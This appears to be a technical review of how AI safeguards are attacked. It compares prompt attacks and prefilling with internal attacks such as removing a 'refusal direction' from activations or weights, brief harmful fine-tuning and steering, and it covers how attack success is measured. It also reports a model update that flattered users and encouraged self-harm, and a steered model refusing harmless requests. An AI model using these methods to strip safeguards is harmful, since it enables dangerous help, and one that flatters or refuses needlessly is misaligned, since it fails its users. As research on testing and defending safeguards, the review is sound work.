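# Internal-state attacks and prompt attacks as threat models for AI safeguards

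## What attackers can access and how success is measured

A safeguard is anything a developer or provider uses to stop a language model from giving harmful help, for example with building a chemical weapon. In a prompt attack, or jailbreak, someone seeking that help chooses the text the model receives and changes nothing else. In an internal-state attack, the attacker changes the numbers the model computes with. Much of the literature calls this model tampering.

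A threat model is a description of what an attacker can access and change, what they want, and how much time, money and skill they have. Prompt attacks fit the threat model of an API-served model, which runs on its provider's computers and which users can reach only through an interface (the API). Internal-state attacks fit that of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and change. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) proposed using internal-state attacks to test both kinds of model. Such a test imitates what real attackers can do to an open-weight model, but for an API-served model it is a stress test, because it gives testers more access than real attackers are expected to have. Its usefulness for API-served models therefore depends on whether a model's resistance to internal changes predicts its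 resistance to prompts that nobody has tried yet.

### From text to answer

A language model's software first splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, often of a hundred thousand entries or more. The model uses a table to replace each token with its embedding, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer multiplies the vectors by fixed tables of numbers, mixes in information from earlier tokens and outputs new vectors, called activations, to the next layer. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token on the list. The software draws one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next.

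The weights are the numbers in the model's embedding table, the tables in each layer, and the table that produces the final probabilities. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same while the model answers. The model computes new activations for each text. A prompt can influence these activations only through the weights, but someone who controls the computer can overwrite the activations directly.

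### In-model and external safeguards

An in-model safeguard is built into the model's weights. The most common is refusal training, which makes the model likely to refuse harmful requests but may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Unlearning is training that aims to remove the knowledge itself, such as knowledge about dangerous pathogens. An attack on refusal training only has to make the model comply, but an attack on unlearning has to restore an ability, so researchers often measure its success with exam questions on the removed subject.

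External safeguards operate outside the model and include input and output filters, account monitoring and bans. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a provider that controls the API can also check who its customers are, patch a faulty model or withdraw it. OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that the April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because it cannot recall the copies. Developers can publish filters with open weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave them out.

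### What the attacker may change

The prompt offers the narrowest access. An attacker can choose any sequence of tokens, and so any sequence of rows from the embedding table, but no values between those rows. The options are finite but far too many to search. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Some APIs also let users write the system prompt, which holds standing instructions to the model, or adjust how randomly the software draws tokens. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) count changes to these settings as jailbreaks too.

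An attacker with access to the embeddings can add a small vector to one of them, giving the model an input that matches no token. With access to the activations, the attacker can make the same kind of change at every later layer. In activation steering, the attacker adds or removes a vector in the activations while the model runs. Removing a single direction can be enough to suppress refusal. Steering does not change the weights, so the effect ends when the attacker stops intervening.

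Changes to the weights persist, and the attacker can share the altered model. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker continues the model's training, typically on examples of compliance with harmful requests, until a safeguard weakens or a suppressed ability returns. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also considers accidental tampering, in which a developer trains a model for a harmless purpose but weakens its refusals.

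Prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it, lies somewhere between prompt attacks and internal-state attacks. Normally the software draws the first token of the answer from

P(first token | request).

If the attacker supplies the first *k* tokens, the model's own part of the answer begins with a draw from

P(token *k* + 1 | request, the attacker's *k* tokens).

Like a prompt attack, prefilling uses only text and doesn't directly edit the model's weights or activations. But the attacker places this text at the start of the model's answer, which the model normally writes itself. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that refusal training often makes refusal words very likely directly after a harmful request. Once the answer already begins with agreement, those words become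 much less likely, and the model tends to continue from there.

Software for running open-weight models generally permits prefilling, but API providers differ. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for everyday purposes such as skipping preambles and enforcing a data format. According to Anthropic's current API reference, *Create a Message*, some models continue a partly written answer and others return an error. Kien Do, writing for the security company TrendAI, found that OpenAI's API and Amazon's Bedrock service block prefilling and that Google's Vertex AI allows it for some models only. He quotes an OpenAI engineer who said the company doesn't offer prefilling because it is "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". A provider can block prefilling without retraining the model by rejecting any request that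 ends with a partly written answer.

The table sets out the usual access in each situation.

| What the attacker changes | Open-weight model | Plain API | API with fine-tuning | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start of the answer | Yes | Only if the provider allows it | Only if the provider allows it | Yes |
| Embeddings | Yes | Normally no | Normally no | Yes |
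| Activations | Yes | Normally no | Normally no | Yes |
| Weights | Yes, in any way | No | Only through the provider's training service | Yes, in any way |
| External safeguards | Can switch them off | Stay in force | Stay in force | Can switch them off |

A provider that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data, test the resulting model and keep its filters running, but these checks can fail. Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that mix a little harmful data into a harmless set, or use training examples built to pass the provider's screening.

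Someone who holds the weights, lawfully or not, has every kind of access listed in the table. They can enter any prompt an API user could, without filters or account monitoring. An API user's attacks are therefore a subset of those available to someone with the same model's weights, so the worst attack using the weights must be at least as harmful as the worst attack through the API. This applies to all possible attacks, but testers try only some of them, so their results give a lower bound on the worst case. An internal-state test gives a conservative estimate of the danger from prompts, meaning one at least as high as the true value, only if the internal attacks tried work at least as well as the best prompt attack anyone will find. Checking this requires experiments with a defined measure of success.

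### Attack success rate and the StrongREJECT score

The usual measure is the attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common form of it. Testers take a set of *n* harmful requests, allow up to *K* answers to each, and have a judge mark every answer as a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Then

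attack success rate = (requests with at least one successful answer) / *n*.

The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds, not the share of attacks that succeed. A request counts the same whether one try in a hundred succeeds or all hundred do.

Many studies also report a StrongREJECT score, which grades how useful a harmful answer would be. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed it after a published prompt attack with a reported success rate of 43% on GPT-4 gave them mostly vacuous or incoherent text. A language model acts as grader. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

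score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies in tone but has no content. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Some researchers report the average score over all requests. Others count each answer above a threshold, such as 0.5, as a success and report the success rate. These measures give different information, because an average of 0.5 can come from full help on half the requests or mediocre help on all of them.

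Souly and colleagues checked the score against 1,361 answers that five people had rated. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was on average 0.01 higher than the human ratings, while scores from a simple search for refusal phrases were 0.48 higher.

### Four choices that change a reported rate

The choice of judge can determine the measured success rate almost by itself. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to three small open-weight models. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 cases (96%) as successes, while a language model that followed the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4 (2.7%). For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers selected for review had only translated the request back into English. Which judge is stricter can also depend on the attack. A third judge,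 a trained classifier, counted 63% of the translation cases as successes but none of the answers to an attack that wraps requests in fiction, where the StrongREJECT-style judge counted 37%.

Judges also make mistakes, and not equally often on every kind of text. If the true success rate is *a*, the expected reported rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − *a*).

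Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe models can look different. Suppose the true success rate *a* is 50% for both models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge recognizes 90% of real successes on the first model and counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured success rate is 60%. If it recognizes 76% of real successes on the second model and counts 16% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 46%. They discuss prompt attacks, but the same arithmetic applies when comparing prompt attacks with internal-state attacks. Strings of nonsense characters in a prompt and excessive changes to the weights may spoil a model's answers in different ways, and a judge may be better at spotting one kind of spoiled answer than the other.

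The number of tries matters because even a rare failure will turn up eventually. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 tries comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. An earlier paper had reported 89% success for one attack on the open-weight model Llama 2 and 31% for a rival, but it used the best of 392 answers per request for the first attack and a single answer for the rival. Repeating a plain request can also work without any other attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent a small version of Llama 2 the same 50 undisguised requests, none succeeded on a single try. With 100 tries each, half succeeded according to the StrongREJECT-style judge, and roughly 42% according to an informal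 reading by hand.

The number of tries a test should allow depends on the threat model. Every try against an API passes through the provider's systems, where monitoring may lead to a ban. A person with a copy of the weights can repeat a request in private as often as their hardware allows. A fair comparison also includes the same number of tries without the attack. Struppek and colleagues tested 23 prefilling strategies in five variants each, so they also sent every request 115 times without prefilling.

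They report two success rates. The any-attack rate is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds. The best-attack rate is the success rate of the single attack that works on the most requests. If there are two attacks and each works on a different half of the requests, the any-attack rate is 100% and the best-attack rate is 50%. The gap can be large in practice. Souly and colleagues tested 37 prompt attacks on three models, and on each model the best single attack had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.74. Choosing the best attack separately for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99.

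Another reason Che and colleagues insist on universal attacks, which have to work on any request, is that a search tailored to one multiple-choice question may find an input that produces the right letter even when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. If one attack raises scores on questions it wasn't fitted to, the knowledge was probably still in the model. Fine-tuning attacks tend to be universal anyway, since the attacker trains the model once and can then ask it anything.

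Finally, testers can require that the attacked model stay capable, since a model that complies with every request but can't understand them is of little use to a criminal. Hossain and colleagues count tampering as successful only if the model largely keeps its general abilities. In their main comparison, they allow a relative loss of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, a search for the most damaging settings can turn up models that score high on harm but have lost much of the skill that would make them dangerous.

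Prompt attacks can also make a model's answers worse, but studies less often count this against them. Souly and colleagues isolated this effect by applying their 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model that others had trained not to refuse. Because Dolphin complies anyway, an attack can only change the quality of its answers. The attacks that most often got past refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores when applied to harmless exam questions.

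A hypothetical example shows how much such choices can change the measured success rate. A tester runs one attack on 20 harmful requests, with five tries each, and collects 100 answers. Of these, 40 contain a refusal phrase, 48 contain none but are vague, garbled or off topic, and 12 give specific, usable help. The 60 answers without a refusal phrase are spread over 19 requests, 11 of which get such an answer on the first try. The 12 harmful answers are spread over 6 requests, 2 of which get a harmful answer on the first try.

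| What counts as success | First try only | Any of five tries |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 11 of 20 (55%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Specific and usable help | 2 of 20 (10%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The tester can truthfully report a success rate of either 95% or 10% from the same 100 answers. If the attack was a fine-tuning run that also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by 15%, the 10% limit on that drop would exclude the run.

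## What changing activations and weights shows about refusal

Researchers can learn what makes a model refuse by changing a suspected cause inside it and checking whether the refusals change too. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Repeating this at different places in the model gave them many difference vectors. They kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behavior least, and called it the refusal direction.

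Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the activations, refusals fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. When they added the direction during 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

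Removing the direction by itself would show only that refusal depends on it, and general damage to a model might also stop refusals. Adding the direction shows that it can produce a refusal when the request gives no reason for one.

### How removing a direction works

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation is (5, 1) and the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of the activation along that direction is

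5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.8.

The part of the activation that lies along the direction is 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.28, 3.04). Subtracting it leaves

(5, 1) − (2.28, 3.04) = (2.72, −2.04).

The result has no component along the refusal direction, since 2.72 × 0.6 − 2.04 × 0.8 = 0. This operation is a projection. It doesn't change the components at right angles to the removed direction, which span all but one of the space's thousands of dimensions.

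This may be why the models kept most of their other abilities. On a broad knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% after the change and 79.9% before it. But scores on a truthfulness test fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. That test includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

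An attacker can also build the subtraction permanently into the weights, so that no layer can write along the refusal direction. This has the same effect on the model's answers. Arditi and colleagues estimate that the computing costs less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights.

Altering the weights did not always work better than a prompt attack. With its standard system prompt, which contains safety instructions, the altered Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of test requests. A prompt attack that searches for a separate string of characters for each request succeeded on 36% with the unaltered model. Without the system prompt, the altered model's rate rose to 62.9%, and anyone who holds the weights can leave the system prompt out. But a tester who kept the system prompt and tried only the altered weights would have underestimated the danger from prompt attacks.

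### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues left open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like danger that leads to refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal. Steering along a harmfulness direction can lead models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model treats the instruction as harmful. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found distinct harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. A model may therefore answer a request that its activations still mark as harmful.

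Whether refusal has only one direction is more contested. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimization instead of averaging. They found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with no negative coefficients. They also found directions that are independent in a stricter sense than being perpendicular, meaning that removing one does not change how strongly the others appear in the activations. In a small Gemma model, removing several of these together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more had a higher success rate than removing the single averaged direction.

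*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. The directions for these refusals typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected how they worded the refusal.

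Removing a direction was more selective. Removing the safety direction suppressed most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing one direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended about 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model. Most directions built from a single kind ended far fewer when removed.

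One well-chosen direction can therefore be enough for an attacker, even if it doesn't describe the whole refusal mechanism. The same findings suggest a defense. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that repeatedly removes the refusal directions a model has already learned, so that the model has to develop another.

A single direction that controls refusal also appears in newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained such models so that disguised harmful requests produce the same activations as plain ones. They then found one direction that produced refusals when added to the original model and restored compliance when subtracted from the trained model. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting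 Harder?*, compared older and newer releases of open-weight models and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder.

### Why brief fine-tuning undoes refusal

A fine-tuning attack can defeat refusal without the attacker locating a refusal direction in the model's activations. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on a small set of harmful examples. The share of test requests that it answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Six updates are very unlikely to teach a model the content of so many answers, so the training changed whether the model gave answers it could already write.

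Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have had no safety training. On harmful answers, the two versions assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens and much more similar ones after that. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with an apology and a refusal. A model can therefore look safe on a test even if safety training has changed little more than how its answers begin.

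Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. Later in training, the model is rewarded or penalized for its own answers. If it already opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no practice in recovering from one.

Fine-tuning exploits the same weakness. The parts of a training example that differ most from the model's predictions change the weights most. In an example of compliance, that part is the opening, because the chat model predicts a refusal there. Once the opening complies, the rest of the answer tends to comply too, as with prefilling. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow in this sense. It reports a method that spreads the change from safety training over a longer passage, in which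 the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer.

### Suppressing a behavior and removing an ability

Subtracting a vector cannot add knowledge of chemistry, so if a model answers a chemistry question correctly after researchers subtract its refusal direction, it already had the knowledge, and refusal training had only suppressed its use.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, showed the difference by changing only the form of the question. They gave two models with 8 billion weights each more than 3,600 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, first in open form and then as multiple choice with an instruction to answer by letter. The models refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. They also chose the right letter about as often on questions they usually refused in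 open form as on questions they never refused. Correct choices are evidence that the models have the knowledge, though a letter alone is of little use to a criminal.

In the Llama model, multiple-choice versions of usually refused questions had only about a third of the open-ended versions' cosine similarity to the refusal direction, close to the level of harmless requests. The pattern was much weaker in the Qwen model. A high score on this kind of exam therefore shows what a model knows, but is little evidence of whether it would refuse an ordinary request for the same information.

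If unlearning removed the knowledge completely, an attacker who switched off refusal would have a model that complied but couldn't give the answer. It is hard to tell from outside whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Epifantsev and colleagues cite Łucki and colleagues (2024), who recovered knowledge from models that had gone through unlearning by examining and altering their internals.

The type of attack affects what a tester can conclude from such a recovery. If removing a vector brings back correct answers, the knowledge must have survived, whereas fine-tuning on material about the subject may have taught the model the answers again.

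### Losing refusal by accident

Developers also use activation steering for ordinary purposes, because it lets them adjust a model without retraining it. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, made one vector to help three open-weight models produce JSON, a structured data format, and another to make them more willing to answer harmless questions. Both vectors had the intended effect. The JSON vector, for example, raised Llama 2 7B's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

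The same vector raised that model's rate of harmful answers to undisguised harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. The willingness vector, which the researchers made from harmless instructions only, raised the rate for Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. Unlike the willingness vector, which was supposed to reduce refusals, a data format has no obvious connection with safety. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' probabilities most at the first few tokens of the answer. An answer that opens with JSON punctuation skips the usual refusal phrase.

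A vector made for another purpose can also happen to point partly against the refusal direction. In the earlier toy example, suppose a formatting vector is (−2, 0). Adding it to (5, 1) gives (3, 1), and the component along the refusal direction drops from 3.8 to

3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap between steering vectors and the refusal direction in six models. They steered the models toward traits such as sycophancy or openness and tested them with two simple prompt attacks. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. For one of the attacks, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest.

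A trait's meaning predicted its effect poorly. For instance, steering toward hostility to LGBTQ people tended to make the models harder to attack. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction, steering had less effect on attack success, which supports the geometric explanation.

Steering that accidentally weakens refusal also matters for models served through an API, because the provider does the steering and an attacker needs only prompts. Xiong and colleagues found that an automated prompt attack succeeded on 77% of requests to the ordinary Llama 2 7B, about 89% after steering for JSON, and 95% after steering for willingness. They advise developers to test a steered model's safety before releasing it. In a preliminary trial, a vector made from both harmless and harmful examples weakened refusal less.

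### Prompts and the refusal direction

These interventions identify causes of refusal inside a model. But in each case an attacker or developer sets the activations or weights directly, so the results cannot show that a user could cause the same change through prompts alone.

There is some evidence that prompts act on the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of characters that made a small Qwen model comply when added to harmful requests. The string reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. Parts of the model that normally draw on the harmful words drew on the added string instead. They tested only one string on one model. Wollschläger and colleagues later searched for strings that would suppress one of their independent directions. The strings they found produced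 harmful answers 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction inside the model.

Prompt attacks written in ordinary language or code have different effects on a model's internal signals. Chua and colleagues found that asking a model to play a character lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Rewording the request lowered the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal, and disguising it as code lowered both. With the first two attacks, both signals became strong again while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to stop it.

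In all of these studies, the researchers tracked only one or a few directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. A prompt can weaken the refusal signal without reproducing steering's other effects on the activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered state exactly. But an attacker needs only a harmful answer, which may not require an exact match.

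## Whether prompts can reach the states that steering produces

Two theoretical arguments about how internal-state attacks relate to prompt attacks lead to opposing conclusions. The first is that an attacker who can change a model's activations as well as its prompt can do everything a prompt attacker can, so a test of internal attacks ought to cover prompts too. The second starts from a proof by Mishra and colleagues that almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state. They infer that failure under steering is not evidence of risk from users who can only write prompts. Both arguments start from true statements, but each needs a further assumption to reach its conclusion.

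### When a larger set of attacks gives a conservative estimate

Suppose an attack consists of a prompt *p* and a change *a* to the activations, where "no change" is one of the options for *a*. Let *H*(*p*, *a*) be the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Then

max of *H*(*p*, *a*) over all *p* and *a* ≥ max of *H*(*p*, no change) over all *p*,

because every prompt attack on the right is also an option on the left. This nested-sets argument is sound for the true worst cases, but not for the results of a tester's searches.

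In a hypothetical example, the best possible prompt attack on a model would succeed on 40% of requests, and the best combination of prompt and activation changes would succeed on 70%. The tester's searches find weaker attacks than these.

| What the attacker may change | True worst case | Best attack the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 40% | 25% |
| Prompt and activations | 70% | 30% |

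The tester sees the combined attack succeed on 30% of requests and the prompt attack on 25%, and may take 30% as a safe upper bound for prompts. That bound is 10 percentage points too low, because the best prompt attack succeeds on 40%. Every prompt attack is also a combined attack, as the argument requires, but the combined search reached less than half of its own maximum. The estimate would have been conservative only if that search had found an attack that succeeds on at least 40% of requests, and the tester cannot know that threshold.

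Internal searches may come closer to their maximum than prompt searches do, because activations vary continuously. An internal search can move them gradually toward a more harmful answer, while a prompt search has to jump from token to token. Che and colleagues found that their internal attacks took less computation than the best prompt attacks. Their claim that internal attacks give conservative estimates is empirical, and it rests on a comparison with known prompt attacks, which stand in for those that nobody has invented yet. In the example, the comparison would be with the 25% rather than the 40%.

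Che and colleagues also appeal to the safety engineering practice of designing buildings for loads several times greater than their intended use. A floor that holds the heavier load will hold the lighter one. The same inference often fails for steering experiments, because the researchers send the plain harmful request and vary only the vector. These experiments include no prompt attacks, so even the strongest attack of this kind can be weaker than the strongest prompt attack. For example, the altered Llama 2 70B described earlier, with its standard system prompt, gave fewer harmful answers than the unaltered model gave under a prompt attack.

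An attacker who could set every activation freely could reproduce the effect of an added prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) expresses that effect as changes to the activations that the model would have computed without the prompt, so making the same changes directly would have the same effect. Ordinary steering is more limited because it adds the same vector throughout, while the changes a prompt makes can differ at every layer and every token of the answer.

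### Why a steered state almost surely has no matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues ask the reverse question, whether some prompt produces the state that steering produces. They describe steering at a chosen layer by the equation

*r̃ᵢ* = *F*(*r̃*₁, …, *r̃ᵢ₋₁*, *sᵢ*; Θ) + λ*v*.

Here *r̃ᵢ* is the steered activation at token *i*, *F* is the model's normal computation, *sᵢ* is the token, and Θ denotes the weights. The steering vector is *v*, and λ sets its strength. A negative λ pushes the model away from a trait, such as refusal. The earlier activations on the right-hand side already include the vector, so its effects carry forward from token to token.

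The proof starts from the fact that there are only finitely many prompts, while activations lie in a continuous space. The states that prompts can produce are therefore separate points in that space, like the whole numbers on a number line, and no prompt can produce the states between them.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) had already proved the next step, that different prompts produce different activations. The proof requires the model's internal functions to be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, *w*² − 3*w* + 2 is zero only at 1 and 2, so a *w* drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being either.

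Nikolaou and colleagues apply this to the squared distance between two prompts' activations, treated as a function of the weights. They construct one set of weights for which the distance is not zero, so random starting weights almost surely (with probability one) give the two prompts different activations. They also prove that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary training steps. Someone could still deliberately build an exception, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. The researchers found no two prompts with the same activations at the last token in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts.

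Mishra and colleagues then add the steering vector to this distance and prove three theorems. If the vector is random, the steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt produces. The same holds if the vector is the difference between two averages, like the refusal direction, even though such a vector depends on the model's weights. An attacker could instead pick a vector that makes the steered activation match some prompt's activation at one token, but the two then almost surely differ at the next token.

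The second theorem requires real-analytic functions and random starting weights, and it also sets conditions on the two groups of prompts behind the averages. Each group must have at least two prompts, the prompts must not all have the same length, and no position can have the same token in every prompt of a group. Chat software technically breaks the last condition because it wraps every request in the same fixed tokens. But both groups share those tokens, so their contribution should cancel when the researcher subtracts one average from the other.

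A more serious limit is that the theorems concern exact equality and set no minimum steering strength. A steering vector a trillion times shorter than usual would also put the model in a state that no prompt matches exactly, yet the model's answers would be practically the same as without steering. A tester therefore cannot infer from the lack of an exact match whether a prompt could cause the same behavior. That depends on how far the steered state is from the nearest state a prompt can produce, and on whether the difference affects the answer.

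Computers also round numbers, and the theorems don't cover the heavy rounding of weights that people use to run models on cheaper hardware. In practice, this rounding seems to make little difference. Nikolaou and colleagues found no matching activations in models whose weights they had rounded to 4 or 8 bits, and Mishra and colleagues saw the same pattern as before in a 4-bit model.

The gaps exist because prompts consist of tokens. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) studied inputs made of arbitrary embeddings instead. They prove that for almost every set of weights in a transformer, the design behind most language models, every possible output of the last layer has an input that produces it. In the proof, each part of the model adds a bounded correction to what it receives, and such a sum can take every value, as *x* + sin *x* does. With suitable embeddings,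 they got GPT-2, a model from 2019, to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

That result applies to attackers who can write embeddings, which is already a form of internal access. Jiang and Haghtalab say that it does not directly cover prompts, and that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it. The newspaper sentence also shows that an internal attack with few enough constraints can make a model output text it never learned, so testers cannot treat the text alone as evidence of a hidden ability.

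### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues measured how large the gaps are in practice, using three chat models with between half a billion and one billion weights. They steered the models away from refusal on ten harmful requests and toward an "evil" persona on ten ordinary questions. Then they looked for prompts that would produce the same activations without steering.

Their main tool was a method by Nikolaou and colleagues for reconstructing a prompt from its activations. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the right activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. The method recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers instead accepted the closest token at each position, they mostly recovered the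 original prompt, and the model answered it normally.

The search at the first position covers the whole vocabulary, so its failure is good evidence that no token matches there. But the method considers only prompts that have the original length and match from the first token onward. A prompt attack can add text and only needs to affect the answer, which begins after the last token of the prompt.

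The researchers also tried many-shot prompts, which put examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the real request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model refused less often. Yet its activations were closest to the steered state with no examples and moved further away as the number of examples grew. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly or stayed about the same.

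Many-shot prompts thus seem to overcome refusal in a different way from steering, which supports the claim that the two attacks put the model in different states. But the model that failed under steering also failed under a prompt, which weakens the practical conclusion. The researchers also showed the Llama model a steered answer and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones. Copying gets nothing new out of a model, but this result shows directly that different internal states can produce identical text.

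Mishra and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. This kind of judge overcounted successes in the comparisons described earlier. In one printed case, the prompt gave 64 examples and then asked for help with hacking, and the model responded by describing a program to promote a secure network. In a later test with the same measure, three of the small models had "success" rates of 48% to 56% with no attack.

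### A model trained to withstand internal changes

That later test used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a simple text attack, a one-word form of prefilling that forces the model to begin its answer with a particular harmless word. On six ordinary models, the text attack succeeded on 77% to nearly 100% of requests, and steering succeeded on 98% to 100%. The result was very different on a seventh model, a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even while something disturbs its activations.

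Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the method to protect models against failures without knowing which inputs would trigger them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a version aimed at particular harmful behaviors. For a harmful request with activations *f*(*x*), each round of training has two parts:

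1. An automated adversary looks for a change δ, no longer than a set limit ε, that makes a harmful answer as likely as possible when the activations are *f*(*x*) + δ.
2. The training then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite δ.

The nested-sets argument, used as a defense, offers hope that a model which withstands every small change to its activations will also withstand prompts that act on it in a similar way. The essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* reports two conditions that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set for such methods. It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably, and the adversary must be able to find a failure easily if there is one. The limit ε helps meet the first condition, since an adversary free to make any change could force bad output from any model. The combined search in the invented example did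 not meet the second condition.

Mishra and colleagues found the following success rates for the ordinary and the trained model.

| Model | No attack | Forced first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The training may not have covered steering. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations at four layers and only at the tokens of the request, whereas steering also adds the vector at the tokens of the answer. The steering vector may also have been longer than the limit ε.

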